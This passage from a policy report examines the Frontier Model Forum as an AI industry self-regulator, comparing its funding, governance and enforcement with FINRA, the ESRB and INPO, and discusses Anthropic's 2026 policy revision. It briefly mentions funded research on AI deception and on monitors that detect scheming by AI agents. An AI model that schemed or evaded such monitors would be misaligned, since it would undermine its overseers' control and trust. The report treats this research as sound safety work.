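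The rule was powerful because dealers earned much of their income from discounts they gave one another. Suppose the banks handling a new bond offered it to the public at $1,000 and to other dealers at $990. A member could buy the bond at $990, sell it to a customer for $1,000 and keep $10. An outsider had to pay $1,000 and could hardly charge more, since the customer could get the same bond elsewhere at that price. Dealers could legally stay out, but then they could make no money on new issues.

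Expelled dealers also lost the discount, so the association could use it to discipline members as well as to recruit them. Established dealers could also have used it to shut out newcomers, so Congress required the association to admit dealers who met its standards and let the SEC overturn a refusal or an expulsion. Without the Act, rivals who agreed to deny outsiders a discount would have risked antitrust prosecution.

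Some firms still stayed out, because their business did not depend on buying from other dealers. In 1964 Congress gave the SEC wider powers to regulate non-members directly, so that they faced comparable rules. In 1983 it ended that parallel system and required almost every broker that dealt with the public to join the association. A few exemptions survived, and in 2023 the SEC narrowed one that had let some high-speed trading firms stay outside FINRA. FINRA now has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas notes that a brokerage has no other association to join.

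Thomas proposes something similar for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency, require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry body, and have the agency recognise the Forum as that body. The thresholds could include computing power, revenue and research spending, and would probably bring in about a dozen companies. This would solve the problem of the sixth developer, at least within the United States. It would not cover a Chinese company that publishes its model for anyone to download, unless the law also applied to those who distribute or use the model.

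Congress has passed no such law, but some proposals would create a privilege more like the dealers' discount. A California bill, SB 813, which was pending when Thomas wrote in April, would license private organisations to verify AI companies and would give the companies they approve some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that because participation would be voluntary, the scheme couldn't stop competitors from underinvesting in safety. The dealers' history suggests that a voluntary scheme can be nearly compulsory if the privilege is valuable enough.

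It is doubtful that protection from lawsuits would be valuable enough to persuade companies to join. Elsewhere in the same article, Thomas argues that a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer that caused it, so developers already give less weight to the lawsuits that would follow. Protection is therefore least valuable against the extreme dangers the Forum was set up to address. It might still attract companies worried about more ordinary claims.

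*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three of the Forum's founders are planning a standards body modeled on FINRA, but that it would begin without government oversight. It would therefore lack the kind of law that made FINRA membership compulsory.

### How shops and console makers made publishers comply

No federal law requires a video game to carry an ESRB rating. A publisher that wants to sell a boxed console game in the United States nevertheless goes through these steps:

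1. It needs a licence from Sony, Nintendo or Microsoft, because their consoles run only games that the maker has authorised. All three require an ESRB rating.
2. It describes the game's content to the ESRB and supplies video of the most extreme scenes. It also agrees by contract to disclose everything relevant and to display the rating correctly.
3. The ESRB's raters assign a category, such as Everyone, Teen or Mature.
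4. The publisher offers the game to shops. Most large American chains will not stock an unrated game, and they generally refuse one rated Adults Only, as the console makers do.

The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding serious content, and can require new labels or a recall. It can collect the fine because the publisher will need a rating for its next game. But if a game sells millions of copies, losing its place in shops is a much greater threat to the publisher than the fine.

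In 2005, players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* found a sex scene that its makers had disabled but left on the disc. The ESRB, the game industry's ratings board, changed the rating from Mature to Adults Only, and major chains stopped selling the game. The publisher, Take-Two, halted production, accepted returns worth more than $20 million and released a new version without the scene, which was rated Mature again. Because stores acted on the rating, the ESRB did not have to win a court case or persuade Take-Two that the scene mattered.

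Console makers and shops had their own reasons to cooperate. The console makers had helped set up the rating system, and the shops did not want parents to blame them for selling violent games to children. Enforcing the rule also costs little now that nearly every major game has a rating, because a shop that turns away an unrated one loses almost no sales. Refusing unrated games would have been harder when the system was new, so early commitments from large chains mattered.

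Publishers can do without an ESRB rating if they avoid consoles and the large shops that require one. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, does not require an ESRB rating, and Apple uses its own age ratings for phone games.

### Who could do this for AI?

As of December 2026, no major cloud provider, insurer, large customer or government is known to require developers to join the Forum. All four groups have some power over developers, but their reasons to use it differ.

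Insurers are an obvious candidate to press AI developers to join, since they already consult INPO's practices when they cover reactors. Thomas is sceptical that they could do much alone. Private nuclear insurers together offer only $500 million per policy, less than the cover for a single airliner, and the government has to provide a further layer. Cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to reduce their clients' risks, but have recently had more success, mainly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. An insurer could make similar demands of an AI developer, but would struggle to judge whether its tests for biological weapons risk were good enough. It might then rely on Forum membership instead, much as shops rely on ESRB ratings rather than reviewing every game themselves. For now, membership would be a poor guide, because the Forum's criteria don't provide for checking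 later whether members still meet them.

Large customers could ask for membership in their contracts. A bank or hospital chain has a reputation to protect, as a toy shop does, but it also wants the best model. Musk described the choice of models for Grok Bot as "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". A buyer who thinks this way won't turn down a better model because its developer doesn't belong to a trade association. Shops could refuse unrated games with little loss because almost all games had ratings. Refusing every AI developer outside the Forum would rule out xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese companies.

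A government could make membership a condition of its contracts without passing a general law. The US government has preferred to deal with companies one by one. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the worked example, losing a contract that size would remove most of the sixth developer's reason to stay out. But officials would first have to decide that a body run by some of their suppliers should control access to government work.

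Cloud providers are closest to the console makers' position, because most developers rent computers from them for training or for serving customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, keep records and help enforce rules, as banks do against money laundering. This is easier for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for everyday use, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use, and found that the technology for fifteen already exists in commercial products. They work well only when the company running the model cooperates, and cloud providers have little control over an open-weight model running on someone else's machines. Developers can also build their own data centres, as xAI has.

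Three of the largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are members of the Forum and could in principle agree to serve only developers that join. They now earn money from outsiders. Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok models to its cloud customers in May 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have both offered models from DeepSeek and Mistral. All three also sell their own models, so refusing to host an outsider would remove a competitor as well as punish a free rider. A court might well see such an agreement as an illegal boycott. The securities dealers could deny outsiders their discounts because Congress had allowed it and had told the SEC to watch for abuse, but the Forum's members have no such permission or supervision.

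## Who pays, and who governs?

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, so its members decide its budget and who runs it. They provided about $3 million in fiscal 2025, and each appoints one director, usually from its policy staff. Nuclear utilities also fund INPO and fill its board, so a body controlled by industry can still be strict. But INPO has about forty times the Forum's funding, and its directors run the companies they come from.

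### Fees and spending

The site Siviq republishes the Forum's first Form 990, the public tax return that American non-profits file each year. It covers July 2023 to June 2024. Members' dues came to $2 million that year, and other income was $1,096. The Forum spent $1.03 million and kept the rest.

Pay and benefits made up 39 percent of the spending, and most of that went to Meserole, the only paid officer. Lawyers cost $202,000 and advertising $165,000, together more than a third of the total. Travel cost another $74,000. Large legal bills are natural when rivals are drafting rules for working together.

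The Forum reported one employee on the return, but the form asks for a calendar-year count, and Meserole had started only in October 2023. The next person joined in March 2024, so the Forum had at most one employee for its first eight months. INPO already had its 36 staff about three months after its founding.

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024, evidently the same twelve months as the tax return, and $3 million for fiscal 2025. These totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 a year, paid at first by the four founders and then by all six members after Amazon and Meta joined. The Forum was also still owed exactly $500,000 in June 2024, which would be one member's fee. If the fee is flat, Anthropic paid as much as Amazon, whose revenue was then hundreds of times larger.

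Charts in the annual report appear to show that programmes, such as issue briefs and working groups, rose from 55 percent of spending to 61 percent between the two years, while administration fell from 42 percent to 35 percent. The rest went on what the Forum calls development, which in its first year meant writing the membership criteria and setting up an application process.

### The budget in proportion

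The Forum's six members contributed $3 million in fiscal 2025, an average of $500,000 each. Over the same twelve months, to June 2025, Amazon took in revenue of about $670 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $371 billion, Microsoft $282 billion and Meta $179 billion, according to the companies' quarterly results. Together they took in $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were too small to change the total much. The Forum therefore received about $2 for every $1 million of its members' revenue.

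This ratio makes the members look stingier than they are, because most of Amazon's revenue comes from retail and most of Meta's from advertising. OpenAI is a fairer case, since it sells little besides AI. Its 2024 revenue was reportedly about $3.7 billion, so a $500,000 fee would be about $135 per $1 million of revenue.

Nuclear operators pay much more by the same measure. In 2024 INPO had 379 employees and revenue of $118.4 million, according to Siviq's *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, and about $110 million of that revenue appears to have come from members. American reactors generated about 782 million megawatt-hours that year. If each megawatt-hour sold for $40, a rough assumption about wholesale prices, the reactors earned about $31 billion. Members would then have paid INPO about $3,500 per $1 million of revenue, or 26 times what OpenAI's fee would represent.

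FINRA is larger still. Its *2024 Annual Budget Summary* (2024) projected revenue of $1,382 million and expenses of $1,333 million. Thomas, who proposes a similar body for AI, notes that FINRA's budget is almost as large as that of the SEC, which supervises it.

| Body | Revenue | What it covers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, fiscal 2025 | $3 million | 6 AI companies | $500,000 per company |
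| INPO, 2024 | $118 million | 94 US reactors | $1.26 million per reactor |
| FINRA, 2024 budget | $1,382 million | More than 3,000 brokerages | Less than $461,000 per firm |

FINRA has about 460 times the Forum's revenue, mostly because it covers far more firms. Its average member pays $461,000, slightly less than the Forum's, but that average is misleading because most brokerages are small and could not afford that much. FINRA bases one of its main charges on each firm's income, so big firms pay far more than small ones.

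A small budget doesn't show that the Forum does its present work badly. Six companies need fewer supervisors than 3,000 brokerages, and writing guidance costs much less than inspecting reactors. The members also contribute labour that doesn't appear in the accounts. When the Forum released its jailbreak framework, an Anthropic executive thanked the security experts at member companies who had put it together.

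The budget does limit what the Forum could become. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, $3 million pays for 15 people, or two or three per member, with nothing left for travel or lawyers. Those 15 would have to cover biology, hacking, the protection of models and the companies' safety policies. They could read what the members publish and ask good questions about it, but they could not independently test every model that six companies release, let alone inspect how the companies store and guard them.

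Wages make the problem worse. Thomas argues that money from industry would let a self-regulatory body pay market rates. INPO has long done this, and in 2024 its chief executive, Robert Willard, received $10.7 million, about three and a half times the Forum's revenue. That was unusually high, but he also received over $5 million in 2023. Market rates in AI can be even higher. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025, enough to run the Forum for three decades.

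### How easily members can withhold the money

Each member's share of the Forum's income may matter more than the total. If one of six equal payers left, the Forum would lose 17 percent of its income, and if two left it would lose a third. Its staff therefore have a reason to avoid offending any of them. Members commit to at least three years of support, which reduces the risk of one leaving. But if that rule applied to the founders from the start, their first commitment ended in July 2026.

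FINRA doesn't depend on any single firm in this way. The average brokerage provides about 0.03 percent of FINRA's revenue, and a firm that stops paying has to leave the business. FINRA files its fee increases with the SEC and phases them in over several years. Its revenue has grown quickly, and its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projected $1,623 million for the year, after rebates.

A secure income creates a different problem, because members may suspect the body of taking more than it needs. FINRA aims to break even over time, and its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) recorded two rebates to members totaling $150 million. Relying on fines would also give a body a reason to find violations. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* states that its operating budget assumes no income from fines and that staff pay doesn't depend on them. Thomas notes that critics still see a conflict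 of interest in how FINRA spends fine money.

INPO is closer to the Forum, since it has a few dozen members at most and no power to tax them. Its revenue has still been steady, staying between $104 million and $118 million in every year from 2013 to 2024, according to ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*. Prices rose by about a third over that period, so its real income fell by nearly a quarter, partly because reactor closures cut the number of reactors from just over 100 to 94. The utilities have let INPO's budget shrink a little, but they haven't used it to weaken the inspections.

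The Forum's record is too short to show the same. Its revenue rose by half in its second year, but if the fee is flat, the whole increase came from two new members joining. It would be a better sign of commitment if the existing members agreed to pay more.

### The AI Safety Fund

Most of the research money connected with the Forum comes from a separate AI Safety Fund. In October 2023, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* described a fund of more than $10 million for independent research. The Forum now puts it at $12 million, four times the Forum's fiscal 2025 revenue.

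The four founding companies contributed, as did Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Amazon and Meta are not among the listed donors. Two of the philanthropic donors have links to the founding companies. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. The Forum's annual report gives a single total for all the donors, so it isn't clear how much the companies put in.

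The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, in 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. They worked on tests for biological dangers, methods of assessing other dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000.

The second group of grantees came from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, received money to build monitors that check an AI agent for scheming without access to its internal workings. The University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

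One of the earlier grants has already produced a test that developers can use. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. Many include original photographs or microscope images, so a model can't simply repeat a textbook. SecureBio and its partners reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the expert virologists who took the test.

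That result is modest evidence of independence, because a company's money had helped pay for a test that made its product look dangerous. But an AI company may not mind hearing that its model knows more than the experts, and the fund still had an outside manager when it awarded that grant.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in bringing opposing groups together, managed the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian's team the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. The second round's calls for proposals went out in late 2024, while Meridian still managed the fund, and the Forum made the awards a year later.

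Researchers who want to examine the members' models now have to apply to an organisation that the members control. Nothing suggests that the Forum has rejected a proposal in order to protect a member, and several of the projects it funded could embarrass one. But a researcher who hopes for a second grant may choose a topic that the companies will like, and nobody outside would be able to tell. SecureBio and another early grantee, Nemesys Insights, received money again in the second round. They may have been among the best applicants, but their repeat grants show why grantees might care about staying on good terms with the manager.

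The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, while Meserole, in a letter in the annual report, puts the amount allocated above $10 million. Either way, less than $3 million of the $12 million is left. The Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research, and has announced no plan to refill the fund.

### The directors

Each member appoints one person to the Forum's operating board. The annual report listed these six:

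| Company | Director | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, global AI and machine learning, Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice president and chief responsible AI officer |
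| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

Five of the six work on policy or public affairs. Foster's title in the report doesn't mention policy, but that is her field at Amazon. The sixth, Crampton, oversees Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI. None of the six runs a laboratory that trains models, and their posts would not normally give them the final decision on whether to release a model.

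The original board was slightly more senior. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, served on it until October 2023. In its first tax return, the Forum estimated that its company directors each spent an average of one hour a week on the job.

On the same return, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors as independent. The fifth was presumably Meserole. "Independent" has a narrow meaning here, since the test on the tax form is mainly whether directors receive pay from the organisation or do business with it. A director who works full time for OpenAI can therefore count as independent of the Forum. The Forum also had a conflict-of-interest policy requiring directors to disclose their financial interests every year, but it had no independent audit and no whistleblower policy. A new body with a tiny staff could reasonably put off the audit and the whistleblower policy. The main conflict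 of interest is that the directors work for the companies the Forum advises, and yearly disclosures do little about it because it is already public.

INPO chooses its directors differently. Place, its head of industry strategy, told Nuclear News that the board consists of utility chief executives, who want INPO to be demanding about their companies' performance. The board had 13 directors in 2024, and each member company has one vote in electing them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* listed 12 chief executives and two company presidents on an earlier board. At least two of those directors needed recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant.

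The directors' rank affects how easily members can act on what their board agrees. If INPO's board agrees that plants need more maintenance workers, its directors can hire them. The Forum's directors would each have to persuade a chief executive and a head of research to accept another month of model testing, when those two may be trying to beat another member to market.

An INPO director also needs votes from other utilities, whereas a Forum director needs only the approval of their own employer, which can replace them. The Forum's method ensures that every company is represented on the board, which is practical with six members. But it also means that no director, except perhaps the executive director, has a duty to consider the problem from any point of view other than a member's.

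The Forum has reasons not to copy INPO exactly. Policy executives probably know more about the Forum's subjects than their chief executives do, and they have more time. Regular private meetings between the heads of six direct competitors would also worry antitrust lawyers more than meetings between utilities that serve separate territories. INPO has no public directors, and its board is as much an industry board as the Forum's, yet its inspections are stricter than the government's by the regulator's own account. INPO can probably manage without outsiders because federal officials and insurers are watching the same plants. The Forum has no comparable authority behind it, so outsiders on its board would have more to add.

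### The advisory board that never appeared

In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board "over the coming months", but it has never announced any members. Neither its annual report nor the governance description it was publishing in September 2026 mentions such a board. The Forum almost certainly never appointed one, since a board meant to reassure the public would be pointless if it were secret.

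The Forum has not explained why. Its founders may have lost interest once the pressure of 2023 passed, or a staff of two may have had no time to organise it. The founders may also have failed to agree on whom to invite. Inexperience is a poor excuse for at least three of the present members, because Google, Meta and Microsoft also belong to GIFCT, the industry body against terrorist content online, whose advisory committee includes governments and civil society.

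Outsiders do contribute to the Forum's work in other ways. The Forum has met every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies, and it drew on their discussions for three of its briefs. It is also inviting public comments on its jailbreak framework. These contributions can improve a document the Forum has already decided to write. An advisory board could also have asked why the Forum was writing that document instead of another, or why it had published nothing on a subject that embarrassed the members.

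### How brokers came to accept public directors

Until the mid-1990s, securities dealers dominated the board and committees of their own association, which later became FINRA. The association also owned Nasdaq, the stock market on which many of its members traded. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for many of the busiest shares.

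This made trading more expensive for customers. Suppose a dealer offered to buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20.25. A competing dealer could have won business by selling at $20.125, but not if every dealer avoided odd eighths. The gap between the buying and selling prices therefore stayed at 25 cents when it could have been 12.5, which earned dealers an extra $125 on 1,000 shares.

The SEC investigated and reported in August 1996 that dealers had followed a pricing convention and put pressure on those who broke it. It also found that the association had known about the convention for years without doing enough to stop it, and that dealers had too much influence over how the association enforced its rules. In the settlement, the association agreed to fill at least half of its board with public and other non-industry members and to spend an extra $100 million on supervision and enforcement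 over five years.

The association had already started to reform itself by then, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman, but it had appointed the committee in late 1994, when the government was already investigating. The changes have lasted. Thomas writes that the SEC now requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry, and FINRA's *2025 Annual Budget Summary* (2025) records that a board of member-firm and public representatives approves its spending.

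Before 1996, the dealers' association had a legal duty to protect investors, a large staff and a government supervisor, yet its members still ignored a practice that was profitable for them all. The Forum's directors could find themselves in a similar position. If they had to recommend the level of biological knowledge at which a model needs stronger safeguards, a high threshold would save every member money, and none of the directors would represent the people who would suffer if it were too high. There is no evidence that the Forum has favored its members in this way, but its structure offers little protection against it.

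Public directors alone would not have ended the pricing convention. The economists had to find the pattern in public trading data, and the SEC had to force the association to act on it. Outsiders can't study the Forum's members in the same way, because most of the relevant test results are private. No agency has the authority over the Forum that the SEC had over the association, so none can order it to add a director.

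Under Thomas's proposal, each AI company would keep a seat on the Forum's board, and independent directors approved by a new federal agency would join them. He thinks independent directors would be especially important in AI because a body with about a dozen powerful members is too small to dilute the influence of any one of them. The Forum could add independent directors without waiting for a law, but directors whom the members chose and could dismiss would be less independent than those Thomas proposes.

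### Keeping safety apart from lobbying

The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill used INPO as one of its models for an oil industry safety body. The commissioners wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, which had long opposed stricter safety rules. They doubted the public would believe the industry was changing its habits if the lobby controlled the new body. They also complained that some of the lobby's technical standards reflected the minimum that all its members could accept.

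The industry still put the Center for Offshore Safety inside its lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. The practical case for this was that the Institute had written technical standards for decades and already employed people who could do the work, while a new organisation would have taken longer to build. The Institute also said it would keep the Center's work separate from its lobbying.

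It is hard to say how much the decision hurt the Center. Its main weakness is that companies can drill without joining, which would be true wherever it was based. But its location gives critics an easy reason to distrust it, because when it reports that its members are getting safer, the finding comes from an organisation whose parent argues for lighter regulation. The nuclear industry avoids this problem by leaving lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute and inspections to INPO.

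The Forum's policy against lobbying counts in its favour. Its founders could have given the work to one of the technology industry's existing lobbies, as the oil companies did, or created a group that also lobbied. The Forum reported on its first tax return that it spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying by its own staff, which supports its claim that it doesn't lobby. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, eight times the Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025.

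The policy also has practical benefits. Officials can read a brief on testing without suspecting that it is meant to defeat a bill. Members can work together on safety while they disagree about legislation, as they did in 2026 over restrictions on open-weight models. A lobbying group would have had to either take a side and possibly lose a member, or stay silent.

Still, the Forum is less separate from its members' lobbying than INPO is from the Nuclear Energy Institute. The people who oversee the Forum largely also shape their companies' positions on AI policy. They may well keep the two roles apart, and someone who knows officials' concerns can be useful on a safety board. But a director who learns that the members can't meet a proposed testing standard may also advise an employer on whether to oppose it.

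The Forum's policy against lobbying is also easier to remove than the legal limit on INPO. INPO is a charity under US tax law and would risk losing that status if it lobbied heavily. The Forum is a business league, so its directors could drop the policy without that risk.

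## What happens to a member that falls short?

The Frontier Model Forum has published no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks a promise or neglects safety. FINRA can bar a broker from the business, the ESRB can fine a publisher, and INPO can give a plant a rating that embarrasses its owner in front of the whole industry. The Forum's directors can discuss a member's conduct among themselves, but no published rule requires them to.

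### What the Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists working groups, guidance, research grants and an information-sharing agreement, but no inspections, ratings of members or penalties. The Forum's *Our mission* says that members' representatives oversee the Forum, but it states no duty for them to oversee one another. The information-sharing agreement is voluntary, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and the new jailbreak framework rates techniques rather than the companies whose models they defeat.

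The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria come closest to a rule. They require applicants to have safety reviews that may delay a release. But a member could overrule its reviewers every time and still truthfully say that a review may delay a release.

The Forum's bylaws may allow the directors to expel a member, as most trade associations' bylaws do. The Forum has never announced an expulsion, a suspension or a reprimand. Expelling a member would probably cost the Forum a sixth of its income, and the company could then complain about the employers of the directors who voted to expel it.

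### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO cannot close a reactor or revoke a licence. Its founders nevertheless gave it what the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, called "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members. INPO applies that pressure in stages:

1. A team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities visits the plant, watches people at work and reads the records. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the industry helps to develop the standards but INPO decides, and it looks for excellence, not compliance with regulations.
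2. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, with the managers responsible for the plant in the room.
3. INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. A plant with a poor rating gets extra visits to check its progress, and INPO may bring the next full evaluation forward.
4. Once a year INPO gathers the chief executives of all its members. By Rees's account, INPO's president showed them the ratings of every utility by name, behind closed doors.
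5. If a chief executive still does not respond, INPO can write to the company's board of directors, who have the power to dismiss the chief executive.

The annual meeting works because the people in the room understand the ratings and have a stake in them. A chief executive can tell shareholders that a bad inspection was unfair, but that is harder to say to forty people who run reactors and fear an accident at the worst plant.

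A poor rating can also make insurance more expensive. American nuclear utilities insure their reactors against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The customers of a mutual own it and share its losses, so a careful utility has a financial reason to want a careless one to improve or pay more.

AI developers have no such insurer. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that the most effective arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers against catastrophe. Trout doubts that one would form unless a law required developers to buy the insurance.

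### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania badly, and INPO noticed early. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later set out the history in a letter that the company passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. According to TMIA, a Pennsylvania group that campaigns on nuclear safety, the inspectors found 431 shortfalls on that visit.

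Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He sent another letter because the managers had been defensive, and INPO sent a team to check on progress. In April 1986 Pate met the company's two top executives privately after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. The regulator also tried persuasion, and its chairman met the chief executive in November 1986. By then INPO had inspected the plant again and raised its rating to 4.

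In March 1987 someone told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company plant had been sleeping in the control room. Investigators confirmed this before the NRC suspended the plant's operation on 31 March (Stello, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988). The NRC said in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it suspended operation because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

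The company's investigators then heard that almost every control room operator had been inattentive or asleep at one time or another. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had rated the plant a few months earlier and missed this. Operators presumably stay awake when engineers from other companies are watching them, so even an intrusive inspection has limits. A body that relies on inspections also needs people inside the plant who are willing to talk.

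After the shutdown, INPO set up a panel of five people from the industry, at the chief executive's request, to advise on the recovery. The company sent the regulator a recovery plan in August 1987 without properly reviewing it with the panel. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because the problem lay at headquarters. INPO inspected again in September and gave the plant another 5. When its team presented the results of a visit in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

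In December the company refused to let INPO read the records of its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. Pate sent his letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. John Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the regulator on 29 January with a note that it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later. The chief executive, Lee Everett, retired in April, and TMIA treats INPO's criticism as the direct cause.

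INPO was only one cause. By January the plant had been shut for nine months, and replacement electricity alone was costing the company about $5 million a month. The governor of Pennsylvania had asked for public hearings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made clear that it rejected the company's attempt to blame the operators. In a later assessment, the commission wrote that the company had produced a comprehensive plan only after considerable prodding by the agency and other outside organisations. The plan brought in new managers at every level up to chief executive.

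INPO had warned the company for 27 months before the shutdown, through ratings, visits and its president's personal influence, but did not get the changes it wanted at headquarters. It then helped to remove the top managers in just over a year, once the plant needed the regulator's permission to earn money. The plant did not restart until April 1989, and a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million. The regulator proposed a fine of $1.25 million. Neither that fine nor a higher insurance premium can have mattered much compared with the cost of the shutdown.

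A regulator can close a plant for breaking the rules, but INPO was still in a better position to tell a private company that it had the wrong executives, because Pate spoke as a representative of the company's peers. He also asked for more than the regulator might have settled for, since he expected it to approve the August plan.

One case cannot show how strong INPO usually is, especially one that became famous because INPO's ordinary methods failed. Many plants have probably improved after a bad rating without any crisis, but INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so the public would rarely hear about them. Still, the private methods worked on companies that knew a regulator could close them. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the Deepwater Horizon commission, told Claims Journal (2010) that a similar body for oil would need strong federal regulation alongside it.

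### Anthropic changes its promise

No AI company is known to have had a failure like Peach Bottom's, but in February 2026 Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, publicly withdrew an important safety promise. In September 2023, it published the first version of its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the 2026 version drops this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It had previously planned to protect its own models strongly enough to stop a government from stealing them, but now recommends this level of protection for the whole industry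 instead.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from the national security community.

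Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Thomas goes too far in saying that competition left the company no choice, because Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

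The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting, notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, this exception covered only an extreme emergency in 2023, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but the next version applied whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was binding, but conclude that being honest about a promise is better than keeping one on paper that the company will not follow.

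### Whether the Forum responded

The Forum does not appear to have commented publicly on Anthropic's revision of its policy, and it lists nothing about the revision among its publications up to the end of July 2026. It published a brief on adversarial distillation the day before the revision, and two weeks afterwards it answered a government agency's questions about AI agents. By the end of July, Anthropic had amended the policy four more times but kept the argument about competitors.

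The directors may have discussed it privately, but they had no obvious rule to apply. Anthropic still publishes its guidelines and still says it would delay a release in some circumstances, for instance if it had a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else. This meets the Forum's criteria, which require only that a company's reviews may lead to a delay.

A stricter standard existed outside the Forum. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Anthropic and the Forum's other members promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Whether the new policy breaks that promise is debatable, because the companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them, and nobody has the job of settling the question.

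### What INPO's tools could have done

A body with INPO's tools could have started with the ambiguous tests. Its inspectors could have seen the results from all six members and given a shared opinion on whether a model had crossed a biological threshold. Anthropic complained that its uncertainty made its case weak when it urged others to act. A finding that six companies had helped produce would have been harder for rivals and officials to dismiss as one developer's worry.

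Inspections could also have made Anthropic's remaining promises more valuable. Under the new policy, it will match its competitors' safeguards, and delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a convincing case for safety. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met. Suppose that Google and OpenAI had both protected such models well and no other company was close to building one. Anthropic would have to match their safeguards only if it knew how good they were. An inspector trusted by all three companies could tell Anthropic this without revealing how the safeguards worked.

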